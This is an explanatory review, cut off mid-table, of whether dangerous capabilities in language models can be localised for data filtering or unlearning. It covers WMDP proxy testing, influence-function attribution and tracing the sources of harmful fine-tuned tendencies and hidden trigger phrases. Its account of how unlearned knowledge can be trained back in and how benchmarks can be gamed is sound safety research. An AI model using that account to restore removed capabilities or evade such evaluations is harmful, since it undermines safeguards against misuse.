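# Whether dangerous capabilities are localised or diffuse in training data and weights

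## What it means for a capability to be localised

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns its abilities from an enormous collection of documents and stores them in billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A model that can teach virology may also be able to help someone build a biological weapon, and developers would like to remove the second ability while keeping the first. Whether they can depends on which documents the model learned the ability from and which weights store it.

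A capability is localised when it sits in a small, identifiable set of documents or weights whose removal eliminates the capability and little else. It is diffuse when it is spread over so many documents or weights that no small removal can eliminate it without losing much else. The difference matters because the main ways of removing a capability work best when it is localised. Data filtering removes selected text before training, which requires that someone can tell the dangerous text from the rest. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, which requires that the weights holding that knowledge can be separated from the rest. A capability can be separable in the documents but not in the weights, or the reverse. Medical knowledge, a harmless example, seems to be fairly easy to separate in the documents and hard to separate in the weights.

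### How a model learns from documents

Training begins with random weights. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text, so a lower loss means better predictions. If a passage reads "the pancreas makes" and the next word is "insulin", a model that gave "insulin" a 1% chance has a loss of about 4.6 on that word, compared with about 0.7 if it gave a 50% chance. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. It moves the weights slightly in those directions and goes on to the next batch of text.

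This long first stage is called pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, an experiment on filtering biological text, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They say modern pretraining collections contain hundreds of millions of documents or more. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset to make the model answer questions, hold a conversation or refuse certain requests.

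Fine-tuning can bring out ability that a model already has. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) fine-tuned their models on 122,000 multiple-choice questions before testing them. Accuracy on similar held-out questions rose from 23%, roughly chance, to 66%. That much fine-tuning is tiny next to pretraining, so most of the gain presumably came from learning how to take the test. For this reason, "capability" in the strict sense means what a model can do when its knowledge and skill are fully drawn out, whether or not it normally shows them. A model that refuses every medical question may still have the medical capability, because its refusals only show how it tends to behave.

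The model is a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 3.3-70B, with 70 billion weights, has 80 of them. Each token enters the stack as a long list of numbers, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. Part of a layer consists of attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "it" can include which disease the word refers to. The rest is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes one token at a time. It contains thousands of units, each of which responds to some pattern in the list by adding something to it. The numbers the model computes as it processes a text are its activations. They change with every word, while the weights are fixed once training ends.

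A page about diabetes changes weights all over the network, as does the page about football after it, so any one weight ends up with traces of a vast number of documents. No step in training assigns a document to a particular place. If medical knowledge does gather somewhere, that is a by-product of training, and only experiments can reveal it.

### Documents, topics and general text

A model's knowledge of a rare medical fact could plausibly depend on a few documents. If a side effect appears in only one obscure case report, a model trained without that report won't learn about it. The knowledge needed to pass a medical exam is too widely repeated to depend on so few documents. Thousands of pages explain what insulin does, for example, so a model can still learn it after any one of them is deleted.

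Yet almost all of the knowledge may still come from text that is recognisably about medicine. If so, removing any single document would make little difference, but removing all the medical text would remove most of the knowledge. Exam performance also requires skills that probably depend little on medical text, such as following a long question, ruling out answers one by one, and working out a dose from a body weight. A model could learn these from detective stories and maths homework, which a filter for medicine would not remove.

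The evidence suggests that medical capability is localised in training text about medicine. When Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of the training data, their largest models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss of performance on the subjects they wanted to keep.

A single topic can still cover a very large number of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge "arises only from a small subset of training documents", unlike tendencies such as toxicity. Their stronger filter, which they deliberately set to remove too much rather than too little, discarded 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or tens of millions in a collection of hundreds of millions. A subset of that size is small only relative to the rest of the data, and nobody could list it by hand.

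Topics also don't line up with document boundaries. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from English pages containing occasional French phrases, such as quoted sayings. A search for French documents would have missed the source. Text about a subject is also not the same as text that makes a model better at it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this problem in their own filter, which looks for medical content even though some influential passages may contain none. For example, a page of organic chemistry could well help with pharmacology.

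A capability is localised only relative to a forget domain, the knowledge an experiment tries to remove, and a retain domain, the knowledge it tries to keep. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the forget domain and biology as the retain domain because biology is so close to medicine that imprecise removal would damage it first. Filtering individual tokens did slightly weaken the model's knowledge of biology, but not of more distant subjects. Weapons-related virology is much harder to separate from vaccine research than medicine is from philosophy, and someone has to judge where the line should run before anything can be measured.

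### Parts of the network

The most direct test of whether a capability is localised in the weights is ablation, which means switching off part of the network and seeing what stops working. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, did this with five open models, skipping one layer at a time and having another model grade how much the answers deteriorated.

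They also transplanted activations between prompts. One prompt described a 75-year-old with memory problems, where the expected answer was dementia, and another a 5-year-old, where it was epilepsy. They copied a single layer's output from one run into the other to test whether that layer could change the diagnosis. From these tests and two other measures, they concluded that Llama 3.3-70B handles most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. In two of the other models, Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, most of the measures pointed to the second half.

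Half of a network is a large part of it. Even within Llama, knowledge about drugs is only loosely localised, stretching from about layer 15 to layer 45. Removing single layers did little harm to the model's performance, which suggests that its layers partly duplicate one another.

*Beyond Memorization* (2025) describes attempts to rewrite individual medical facts in three smaller Llama and Qwen models. The edits worked best in layers 4 to 8, and in the Qwen model they also worked fairly well in deep layers. A successful edit shows that changing a layer can change the answer, but not that the fact was stored in that layer, let alone only there. Medical knowledge in these models seems to be roughly localised, in a region that varies with the model and with the method used to find it.

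If ablating a handful of MLP units reduced the exam score to guessing, the knowledge might be gone, or the units might only have carried it to the output, leaving it intact elsewhere. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *The WMDP Benchmark* when testing their own unlearning method. They trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to look for the missing knowledge, and these did only slightly better than chance. They acknowledge that the method does not stop people who have the weights from training the knowledge back in.

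Recovery after further training is the harder test to pass. If a little further training restores the medical score, the knowledge was probably suppressed rather than absent. If the score climbs only as slowly as it would in a model never trained on medical text, absence is the better explanation.

It also matters whether a capability became concentrated through ordinary training or because developers designed the training to concentrate it. Rathi and Radford, reviewing the failures of unlearning, write that models are "not organized in a way that naturally lends itself" to surgical removal. Their remark is about ordinary training. Gradient routing instead controls which weights each kind of data may update, so that chosen knowledge gathers in a part that developers can later remove. If a model trained this way held its medical knowledge in one part, that knowledge would be easier to remove,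 but this would not show where ordinary training puts medical knowledge.

### Why the experiments use stand-ins

Almost all public experiments in this area use a proxy, which is a harmless body of knowledge or a test that stands in for the dangerous capability. Researchers do this partly because a public dataset of truly sensitive information would itself help attackers, as Li and colleagues point out, and partly because of cost. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show any measurable dangerous capability. Even on medical exams, their smaller models were too weak for the scores to be meaningful. Applying a result about medicine to weapons therefore requires an extra assumption, which the experiment itself can seldom check.

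WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the most widely used of the stand-ins that are closer to the real concern. Li and colleagues built it at a cost of more than $200,000. It consists of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Specialists first outlined how an attacker might use a language model, then wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor to dangerous knowledge, closely related to it or a component of it. The questions go beyond textbook science, which a model ought to keep, but leave out actual recipes. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team took legal advice on export controls.

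WMDP had 4,157 questions when it launched in March 2024. A month later, the maintainers dropped some cybersecurity questions because they were too long and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse, according to project notes mirrored on ecosyste.ms. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a public implementation of the test, uses the current set of 3,668 questions, more than half of which concern cybersecurity.

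Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for knowledge of more hazardous facts. But both sets test factual knowledge in the same format, and neither tests whether a model can carry out a task.

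Li and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, while a high score leaves open whether it can combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The test also measures factual knowledge imperfectly. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%. They therefore made a stricter set of 868 questions, removing those that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also note that no version of the test covers abilities such as reasoning over images or using software tools.

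How much this leaves out is visible in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which put four open-weight models through WMDP and a battery of more practical tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Choose the right fact from four | 78–86% |
| BioLP-Bench | Find the mistake that would ruin a laboratory protocol | 12–25% |
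| WMDP, cybersecurity | Choose the right answer from four | 61–71% |
| Hack The Box | Break into ten practice machines, using tools over many steps | None fully broken into |

Part of the biology gap comes from the format, since BioLP-Bench asks open-ended questions and models can't score by guessing among four options. The gap in cybersecurity is harder to explain away. Even with hints, the models completed 41% to 54% of the intermediate steps on average and never finished a machine. None of the four was among the strongest models of 2026, and a stronger one might well finish one. The facts and the skill may have different sources, which makes localisation harder to study. Facts about a laboratory technique probably come from text about that technique, whereas the skill of working out why an experiment failed could come from almost any account of people fixing things. An experiment that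 removed the facts and measured only WMDP would not show whether the skill remained.

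## How influence functions trace an output to training documents

The most direct way to learn whether a document affects a model's answer is to retrain the model without it. If the original model gives "insulin" a 50% chance after "the pancreas makes" and the retrained one gives it 49%, the document raised the probability by one percentage point. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. It is the usual standard for judging data attribution methods, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output.

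Retraining a large language model without each training passage in turn is impractical. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) studies an 8-billion-weight model trained on 365 million passages, so testing every passage would take 365 million further training runs. Even small tests need many runs, because training involves chance and two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. One experiment in *LoRIF* (2026), which presents a more efficient attribution method, measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a set of 1,024. The researchers repeated the whole comparison 50 times to average out chance, which took 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards.

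An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight in training. The calculation uses the finished model and requires no retraining.

### The formula

The calculation starts from a query, which is a prompt together with the answer to be explained. The influence of a document d on a query q is

influence(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

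L is the loss, so L(q) measures how badly the model predicts the answer and L(d) how badly it predicts the document. ∇L is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. H is the Hessian, a table of how the average training loss curves as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The ᵀ means that the last step multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results.

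The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. At the end of ideal training the average loss is at a minimum, and the pushes that all the documents exert on the weights cancel out. Taking one document away upsets the balance by an amount proportional to its gradient, ∇L(d). The weights then shift until the pushes balance again, and H⁻¹ converts the missing push into the size and direction of that shift. Multiplying by the query gradient, ∇L(q), gives the effect of the shift on the answer. Divided by the number of training documents, the result estimates how much the loss on the query would rise without d. A positive score therefore means that the document helped. (Some papers put a minus sign in front, which reverses the reading.)

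The Hessian matters because some weights are much harder to move than others. In a model with two weights, if the document and the query both have the gradient (1, 1), each weight contributes 1 to the score when the Hessian is ignored. If the training loss has a curvature of 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second, the first weight contributes only 0.01 and the second still contributes 1. Removing a document hardly moves the first weight, because even a small move would make the model much worse at predicting the other training documents.

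### Making it affordable

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 8 billion weights it has 64 quintillion entries, far too many to store or invert. Every method for large models replaces it with something smaller.

The crudest approximation leaves out the inverse Hessian. The score then measures the similarity of two gradients by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. This takes little compute but is noisy. Long documents tend to have large gradients, so they can score highly on unrelated queries.

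Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, corrects for this in several steps. It divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size, so that a few weights with unusually large gradients can't dominate. It compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. It then uses an approximate Hessian, built from how the compressed gradients vary together, to reduce the importance of patterns that many examples share, including the wording of the question template. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length, so that long documents lose their advantage. The compressed gradients for all 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes.

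Chang and colleagues tested this on about 5,400 factual questions and compared it with BM25, a standard search method that matches words without using the model. They checked whether the top ten passages included one that supported the fact. They also gave the trained model one extra training step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability after one training step |
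|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, without the Hessian or equal lengths | 1.5% | 0.04 points |
| The same, with equal lengths | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |

Most of the improvement came from equalising the lengths, a much simpler correction than the Hessian. The table also shows that TrackStar was better than word matching at finding passages that change the model's answer, but worse at finding passages that state a fact. However, the extra training step measures how a passage would affect the model now, which may differ from how it affected the model during training. Measuring that original effect would require retraining.

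EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) keeps more of the Hessian's structure. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own table, which EK-FAC approximates by combining two smaller ones. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other records how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table would have a trillion entries and the two small ones about a million each. EK-FAC then measures the curvature again along each direction the small tables define. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion weights, though only for the weights in the MLP blocks and with a fraction of the pretraining text.

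### Why redundant documents get low scores

Even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out retraining can be misleading when a model can learn the same thing from several documents. Suppose, for illustration, that ten documents contain a fact and the model has an independent 0.5 chance of learning it from each. The probability that the model learns the fact is 1 − 0.5^10, or about 0.999. With one document removed, the probability is still about 0.998.

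Each document therefore has an effect of about 0.001, and the ten effects add up to about 0.01. Yet removing all ten lowers the probability from 0.999 to zero, a change about 100 times as large. If only one document stated the fact, its effect would be 0.5. A group of documents can therefore be important even when each one has a low score.

One would expect uniformly tiny influence scores from a capability that is diffuse in the training data, but also from one localised in a clearly recognisable topic with many documents. For example, even if a model's knowledge of insulin came entirely from the many pages about insulin, each page could have a score close to zero.

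The usual way to score a group is to add up its members' scores, which would give 0.01 in the example. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores are additive because the approximation treats every effect as linear, and that real retraining is not additive. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) also notes that related examples can have a combined effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

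In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed many kinds of groups from real datasets. They found that the effects predicted by the sums correlated well with the actual effects, even where the predicted sizes were badly wrong. The sums could therefore still help to decide which of two groups matters more. But their mathematical analysis showed that the correlation need not hold for all data.

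Heo and colleagues add a term for every pair of examples in the group, based on whether the two shift the answer in the same direction. In six tests, their estimates followed the results of retraining without the group much more closely than plain sums did. The largest model in those tests was a small image classifier. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces grammatical knowledge in a language model with 67 million weights, acknowledges that influence functions may miss redundant groups. Checking its method by removing groups of sentences required training 270 models. Removing a whole group and retraining remains the more convincing test, and data filtering experiments do this on a larger scale.

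### What the formula leaves out

The derivation assumes that training ends at a minimum, but language model training generally doesn't. Developers stop earlier to save money and to avoid fitting the training data too closely. The loss also has flat directions, in which many settings of the weights do equally well, so the Hessian has no inverse. Away from a minimum, the loss may also curve downwards. Researchers usually replace the Hessian with a related table that has no downward curvature, and add a small constant, called damping, to make it invertible.

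These repairs change what the formula estimates. Grosse and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Bae and others, explain that it now approximates how the finished model would change if the document counted for more while the model was kept close to its present weights and outputs. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes this quantity as meaningful even where it disagrees with leave-one-out retraining. But it is more local, and Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network. If a skill emerged from such a reorganisation, the documents that triggered it might have unremarkable scores when the finished model is analysed.

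Another problem is that influence scores depend partly on chance. *f-INE* (2025) reports that shuffling the training data can change them considerably. In one comparison, the same example had a high influence when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came late. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that attribution methods should predict the whole range of models that could result from a dataset. In a simple curve-fitting task, the data point with the largest effect on the average prediction was different from the one with the largest overall effect on the distribution. Removing the second point hardly moved the average but made the results of training far less certain.

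Their paper also partly defends influence functions. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the scores approximate the result of following a document's effect through a sufficiently long training run, even if the loss is not shaped like a simple bowl. This helps explain why the formula can work despite its unrealistic derivation, but it does not guarantee that a particular score is accurate.

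Other methods follow the training run step by step, so they need no minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that existing versions had a large avoidable error because they assumed the simplest rule for updating weights, while most modern models use a more complicated one called AdamW. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects on GPT-2 from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the size of the training steps. For a Llama model with about a billion weights, the correlation rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67. The true effect was measured by leaving an example out of one update, which is easier to predict than the effect of never having trained on the document.

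### A poor showing in 2024, and the replies

Influence scores would be useful, regardless of the theory behind them, if they reliably picked out the right documents. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that they mostly did not. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-weight models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, took a harmful response from the fine-tuned models, and checked whether the training example with the highest score was also harmful.

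When half of the examples were harmful, three gradient-based methods were right 92.5% to 95% of the time on Llama 2. When only 8% were harmful, their accuracy fell to between 0.1% and 7.3% on Llama 2, and was 10% to 21% on Mistral. RepSim, a much simpler method that compares the model's activations on the training and test examples, was right at least 96% of the time on both models. It also did better at matching test examples to training examples of the same category and at finding examples with hidden trigger phrases.

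Li, Zhao and colleagues gave three reasons for the failure. First, damping can dominate the approximate Hessian, leaving little more than gradient similarity. Second, fine-tuning may not settle at a minimum. Third, changes in the weights may not correspond to changes in behaviour, since fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless data moved Llama's weights by about the same distance but had completely different effects on its safety. The third argument is weaker than the others, because influence functions measure the change in weights along the direction that affects the query, so two changes of equal size can have very different scores.

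The study was also limited in scope, since it updated only a small set of added weights during fine-tuning and did not test EK-FAC. Its harmful-data test concerned the tendency to comply with harmful requests, not a capability. The study is good evidence that several methods available in 2024 were unreliable for sorting fine-tuning data, but much weaker evidence about tracing knowledge acquired in pretraining. For that task, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) have since found in *Under the Influence* that high-scoring examples are relevant on average.

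RepSim's success may also have depended on the task. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods based on gradients, activations and shared words ranked the training data quite differently, and their level of agreement varied with the task. They seem to measure different kinds of relatedness. Activations could be a good guide to whether a text is harmful in general but a poor way to find which text taught the model a specific fact.

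### Tracing invented facts

A test of fact tracing needs facts whose source is known for certain, so Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented facts for *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on documents about computer functions that always return the same value and about arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues. Since the pretraining data could not have contained these facts, any correct answer had to come from the new documents. The researchers could then change one property of the dataset at a time.

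The researchers first varied how many differently worded documents taught each fact. If a fact had 50 documents, they counted how many of those were among the 50 highest-scoring documents in the training set. For the function facts, TRAK, an older method related to TrackStar, found about 90% of the right documents when there was one per fact and less than 10% when there were 50. EK-FAC's rate fell from 70% to 45%. Adding distractors, documents worded like the question but about an irrelevant function, reduced TRAK's rate to almost zero and lowered EK-FAC's further. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method found more than 32% of the right documents.

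BM25 did well throughout because the invented names were easy to match. RepSim, so successful in 2024, did poorly in every setting.

This problem differs from the one in the ten-document example, where even an exact leave-one-out score would be tiny. Here, only the ranking mattered, and the methods often failed to score the right documents above the wrong ones. Yu and colleagues traced the failure to how the methods add up a document's score. The evidence for a fact is usually in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it. The standard loss makes this worse, because its gradient for each token includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. If the model has learned a fact well enough that p is 0.99, the token that states it keeps only a hundredth of its weight in the calculation.

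Using a different loss for the attribution, the negative log-odds −log[p/(1 − p)], removes that factor. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, plain gradient similarity found 1% of the right documents with the original loss, 35% with the new loss, and 100% when it also counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. A separate experiment on real facts checked the rankings by removing the top-scoring documents and retraining. The largest removal reduced factual accuracy by 40% instead of 8% when TRAK used the new loss, and by 46% instead of 30% when EK-FAC used both changes. Counting only the top tokens made little difference in this experiment, so the 100% result in the first test is probably due in part to its artificial documents.

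The invented facts were deliberately confined to known sets of documents, and standard methods still missed most of them in the harder settings. So the failure of one of these methods to find a concentrated source for a capability is weak evidence that the capability is diffuse. The benchmark covers only fine-tuning and single-token answers, so it is a distant proxy for knowledge acquired in pretraining and an even more distant one for the ability to plan a laboratory procedure.

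### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

The wording of a single answer can also distort the result. Someone investigating why a model gives malicious advice wants to find the source of the malice, but a score based on one malicious reply also credits text that resembles the reply in other ways. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the loss on the query with the strength of a feature, a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept, and keeps the rest of the formula. The score then estimates how much a training example contributed to the activation of that concept in the model.

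In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Standard influence functions pointed to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence pointed to text about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, most of it from the harmful half of the training set.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence more systematically on four datasets that can make a model behave badly well beyond the subject they cover. Half of each dataset was ordinary, and the other half contained insecure code, bad medical advice, mistaken arithmetic or objectionable opinions. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model, and had another model rate how "evil" its answers were. Concept Influence beat standard influence functions on all four datasets.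 Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples with the highest scores could produce a model that behaved worse than one trained on everything, so a small part of the data accounted for much of the effect.

A shortcut that only compares each example's activations with the concept direction was about 20 times faster, taking 57 seconds per 1,000 examples. It sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic dataset, where the flawed text has little obvious connection to evil, but it did better than the other methods on a collection of real conversations. There, training on the 5% of examples it ranked safest gave an evil rating of 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for training on all the examples. The score for following instructions was 67% in both cases.

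These results concern tendencies that appear after a small amount of fine-tuning. A single direction for "evil" may capture such a tendency fairly well, but it is less clear that one could represent a capability such as virology, which combines thousands of facts with general skills. Someone must also choose the concept beforehand, so the method can miss sources that contribute to the capability without activating that concept.

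## What tracing shows about facts and skills

Researchers have used influence functions, despite their weaknesses, to study what kinds of pretraining documents a model's answers depend on. The results suggest that a fact depends mostly on text about its subject, while a skill depends on text that helps with many problems. Neither usually comes from just a few documents. But the contrast is less clear-cut than it seems, because removing the sentences that seem to support a fact often doesn't remove the fact from the model.

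In 2023, Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to language models with billions of weights. Their four models had between 810 million and 52 billion weights. The answers they traced included simple factual completions, maths problems, computer code and conversations with an AI assistant. For most of these answers, they scored the influence of at least 10 million training passages of 512 tokens each.

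### How concentrated influence is

A score of 1 in this study means that one more copy of a passage in the training data would make the whole answer about 2.7 times as likely. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage reached 1 for any of the eight answers that Grosse and colleagues plotted. Suppose a model without the relevant training had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the right answer. If the effects of passages added up on a logarithmic scale, it would take about 140 passages with a score of 0.1 to make that answer nearly certain. The researchers concluded that the answers they examined came from the combined effect of many passages.

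The influence was still far from even. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the answer. But 1% of several million passages is tens of thousands. The percentages are rough because they ignore passages with negative scores, and Grosse and colleagues suspect the true concentration is higher.

For six answers that repeated famous passages, such as the Gettysburg Address, the method always gave the top ranks to training passages containing the same words. Even so, the best match for Tolstoy's line about unhappy families scored only 0.009, presumably because one more copy of such a familiar sentence would hardly change the model. Apart from quotations like these, the researchers found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence from its training data, and no answer for which a single passage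 dominated.

They also calculated how much of the influence came from each layer of the network. Averaged over 50 answers, the influence was spread almost evenly across the lower, middle and upper layers of the largest model. This is only weak evidence that knowledge is diffuse in the weights too, because the average hides distinctive patterns across the layers for individual answers.

### Larger models and less similar text

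The passages that mattered for a skill changed with the size of the model. One maths problem asked how many clips a girl sold in two months if she sold 48 in the first and half as many in the second. For the smallest model, one of the highest-ranked passages came from a lawsuit about the clips that secured a lift. For the largest model, the top two passages didn't mention selling clips, but both worked through a calculation. One solved a trigonometry problem, and the other explained why people's friends tend to have more friends than they do.

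For questions about simple facts, the highly ranked passages changed less with model size. For a question about how economists measure inflation, highly ranked passages contained the answer, the Consumer Price Index, at every model size.

Language also became less of a barrier as models grew. Grosse and colleagues took the English passages that most influenced two English conversations and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of those conversations. The passages had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew steadily with model size. If these trends continue in larger models, a search for text that resembles a dangerous request will find a smaller share of the text that helps a model answer it.

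Yet the scores were surprisingly sensitive to word order. To test this, the researchers invented a country, Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff, and calculated how much various made-up training sentences would help a model to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Sentences that mentioned the office before the name scored high even when the wording was quite different, but those with the name first scored much lower. Deleting everything except the name from the name-first sentences didn't change their scores, so the stated connection between the man and the office contributed nothing. Similarly, moving the Mandarin sentences in one training passage ahead of their English equivalents reduced the passage's influence on an English-to-Mandarin translation from 0.116 to 0.030.

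Grosse and colleagues offer a possible explanation. A model's lower layers begin processing the words it has already read, while its upper layers work out the details of the next word, so learning to predict "Pfaff" after "Astrobia" may change different weights from learning to predict "Astrobia" after "Pfaff". They add that a full training run might still teach a model to reverse a fact. But a document can clearly state a fact and still have a negligible score for a question about it, so a list of the highest-scoring documents may omit some that a developer would want to remove.

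### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared facts and skills directly in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 maths questions, writing out its working for the maths. The maths questions involved two-step calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving simple equations with one unknown. The study then took a sample of 5 million pretraining documents, containing 2.5 billion tokens, and used EK-FAC to score each document's influence on each answer.

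Comparing the scores for each pair of questions showed that documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with other slope questions, even though the numbers were different. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation, so each fact seemed to depend on its own set of documents. Similar wording does not explain the difference, because control questions that looked like the maths questions but required no reasoning mostly showed no correlation either. However, some of the correlation seemed to come from how the models laid out their working.

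The researchers also searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for the answers. For the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the maths questions. For the larger model, whose factual questions were more obscure (such as the year the Beinecke Library opened), the figures were 30% and zero. For 13 of the 20 sums, the sample did contain the result of at least one step, but in documents that ranked below the top 500.

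Many of the highly ranked documents showed how to do the calculation. Code or equations for finding a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common near the top of the maths rankings as in the pretraining data, and other sources of code were about twice as common.

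This suggests that, for the purpose of removal, skills are more diffuse than facts. If each fact has its own documents, deleting them should remove that fact and little else. Deleting the documents that demonstrate how to find a slope would affect every slope question and probably other abilities, since the model also learns JavaScript from a page of JavaScript that calculates a slope. Individual documents also usually had less influence on the maths answers than on the factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer, so a developer would presumably have to delete more of them to have the same effect.

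However, in the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly bigger share of the total positive influence on maths answers than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues warn that this could be noise, but they also suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it. If so, a fact could depend on more documents than a skill does and still be easier to remove, because those documents contribute little else to the model.

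The study also found little sign that a common set of documents teaches reasoning in general. Scores for different kinds of maths question were mostly uncorrelated, so finding slopes and solving equations seemed to depend on largely different text, although code ranked highly for both. Each narrow procedure might therefore be localised in text about it, much as medical knowledge seems to be localised in medical text.

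Another limitation is that the sample of 2.5 billion tokens might not include any of the most important documents for the maths questions if those documents are very rare. The true sources could then be more concentrated than the results suggest. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such elementary calculations, especially as the documents they found were clearly relevant. They could not repeat the pretraining to check. In a separate test on fine-tuning data, removing the documents with the highest EK-FAC scores and retraining reduced accuracy significantly more than removing random ones.

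The rankings of individual documents may also be unreliable. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 400 times on different subsets of a dataset and compared the real effects with what several attribution methods predicted. EK-FAC's predictions had an average rank correlation of only 0.26 with the real effects. A pattern across 5 million documents can still be detected despite that much noise, so the contrast between facts and procedures is more trustworthy than any one document's rank.

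### Removing the sentences behind a fact

If a fact has its own set of documents, removing them before training should keep the model from learning it. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this in November 2026, using models small enough to train from scratch. They mainly wanted to check the influence scores. A sentence about Paris might score highly for a question about the capital of France because it states the answer, or merely because it contains the word "Paris".

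In their test, they split the training text into sentences that carry a chosen property, such as a particular fact, and sentences that don't. They train one model on all the text and another without the chosen sentences, to confirm that the model learned the property from them. They then calculate influence scores for the questions that only the first model gets right, and check whether the chosen sentences score highest.

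For the factual part, the researchers used a public set of facts that each link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. For each fact, a model ranked an average of about 32 possible answers in three differently worded sentences. A fact counted as known only if the right answer came first in all three. To give the models a fair chance to learn the facts, the researchers kept only the 3,221 whose two entities appeared together in at least ten sentences of the English Wikipedia, the models' main training text.

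For every fact the first model had learned, they then removed all sentences that mentioned both of its entities. Earlier work by Nadkarni and others had found that this alone was only partly effective, so they also removed sentences that mentioned just one of the two. They made an exception for entities that appeared in 30,000 sentences or more, because removing every mention of France, for example, would have changed the training text too much. In total they removed 2.3 million sentences, or 1.2% of the text. They repeated the experiment with part of Common Corpus, a large collection of freely usable documents.

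| Training text | Facts tested | Known before and after | Lost | Gained | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 398 | 261 | 158 | 20.5%, 17.3% |
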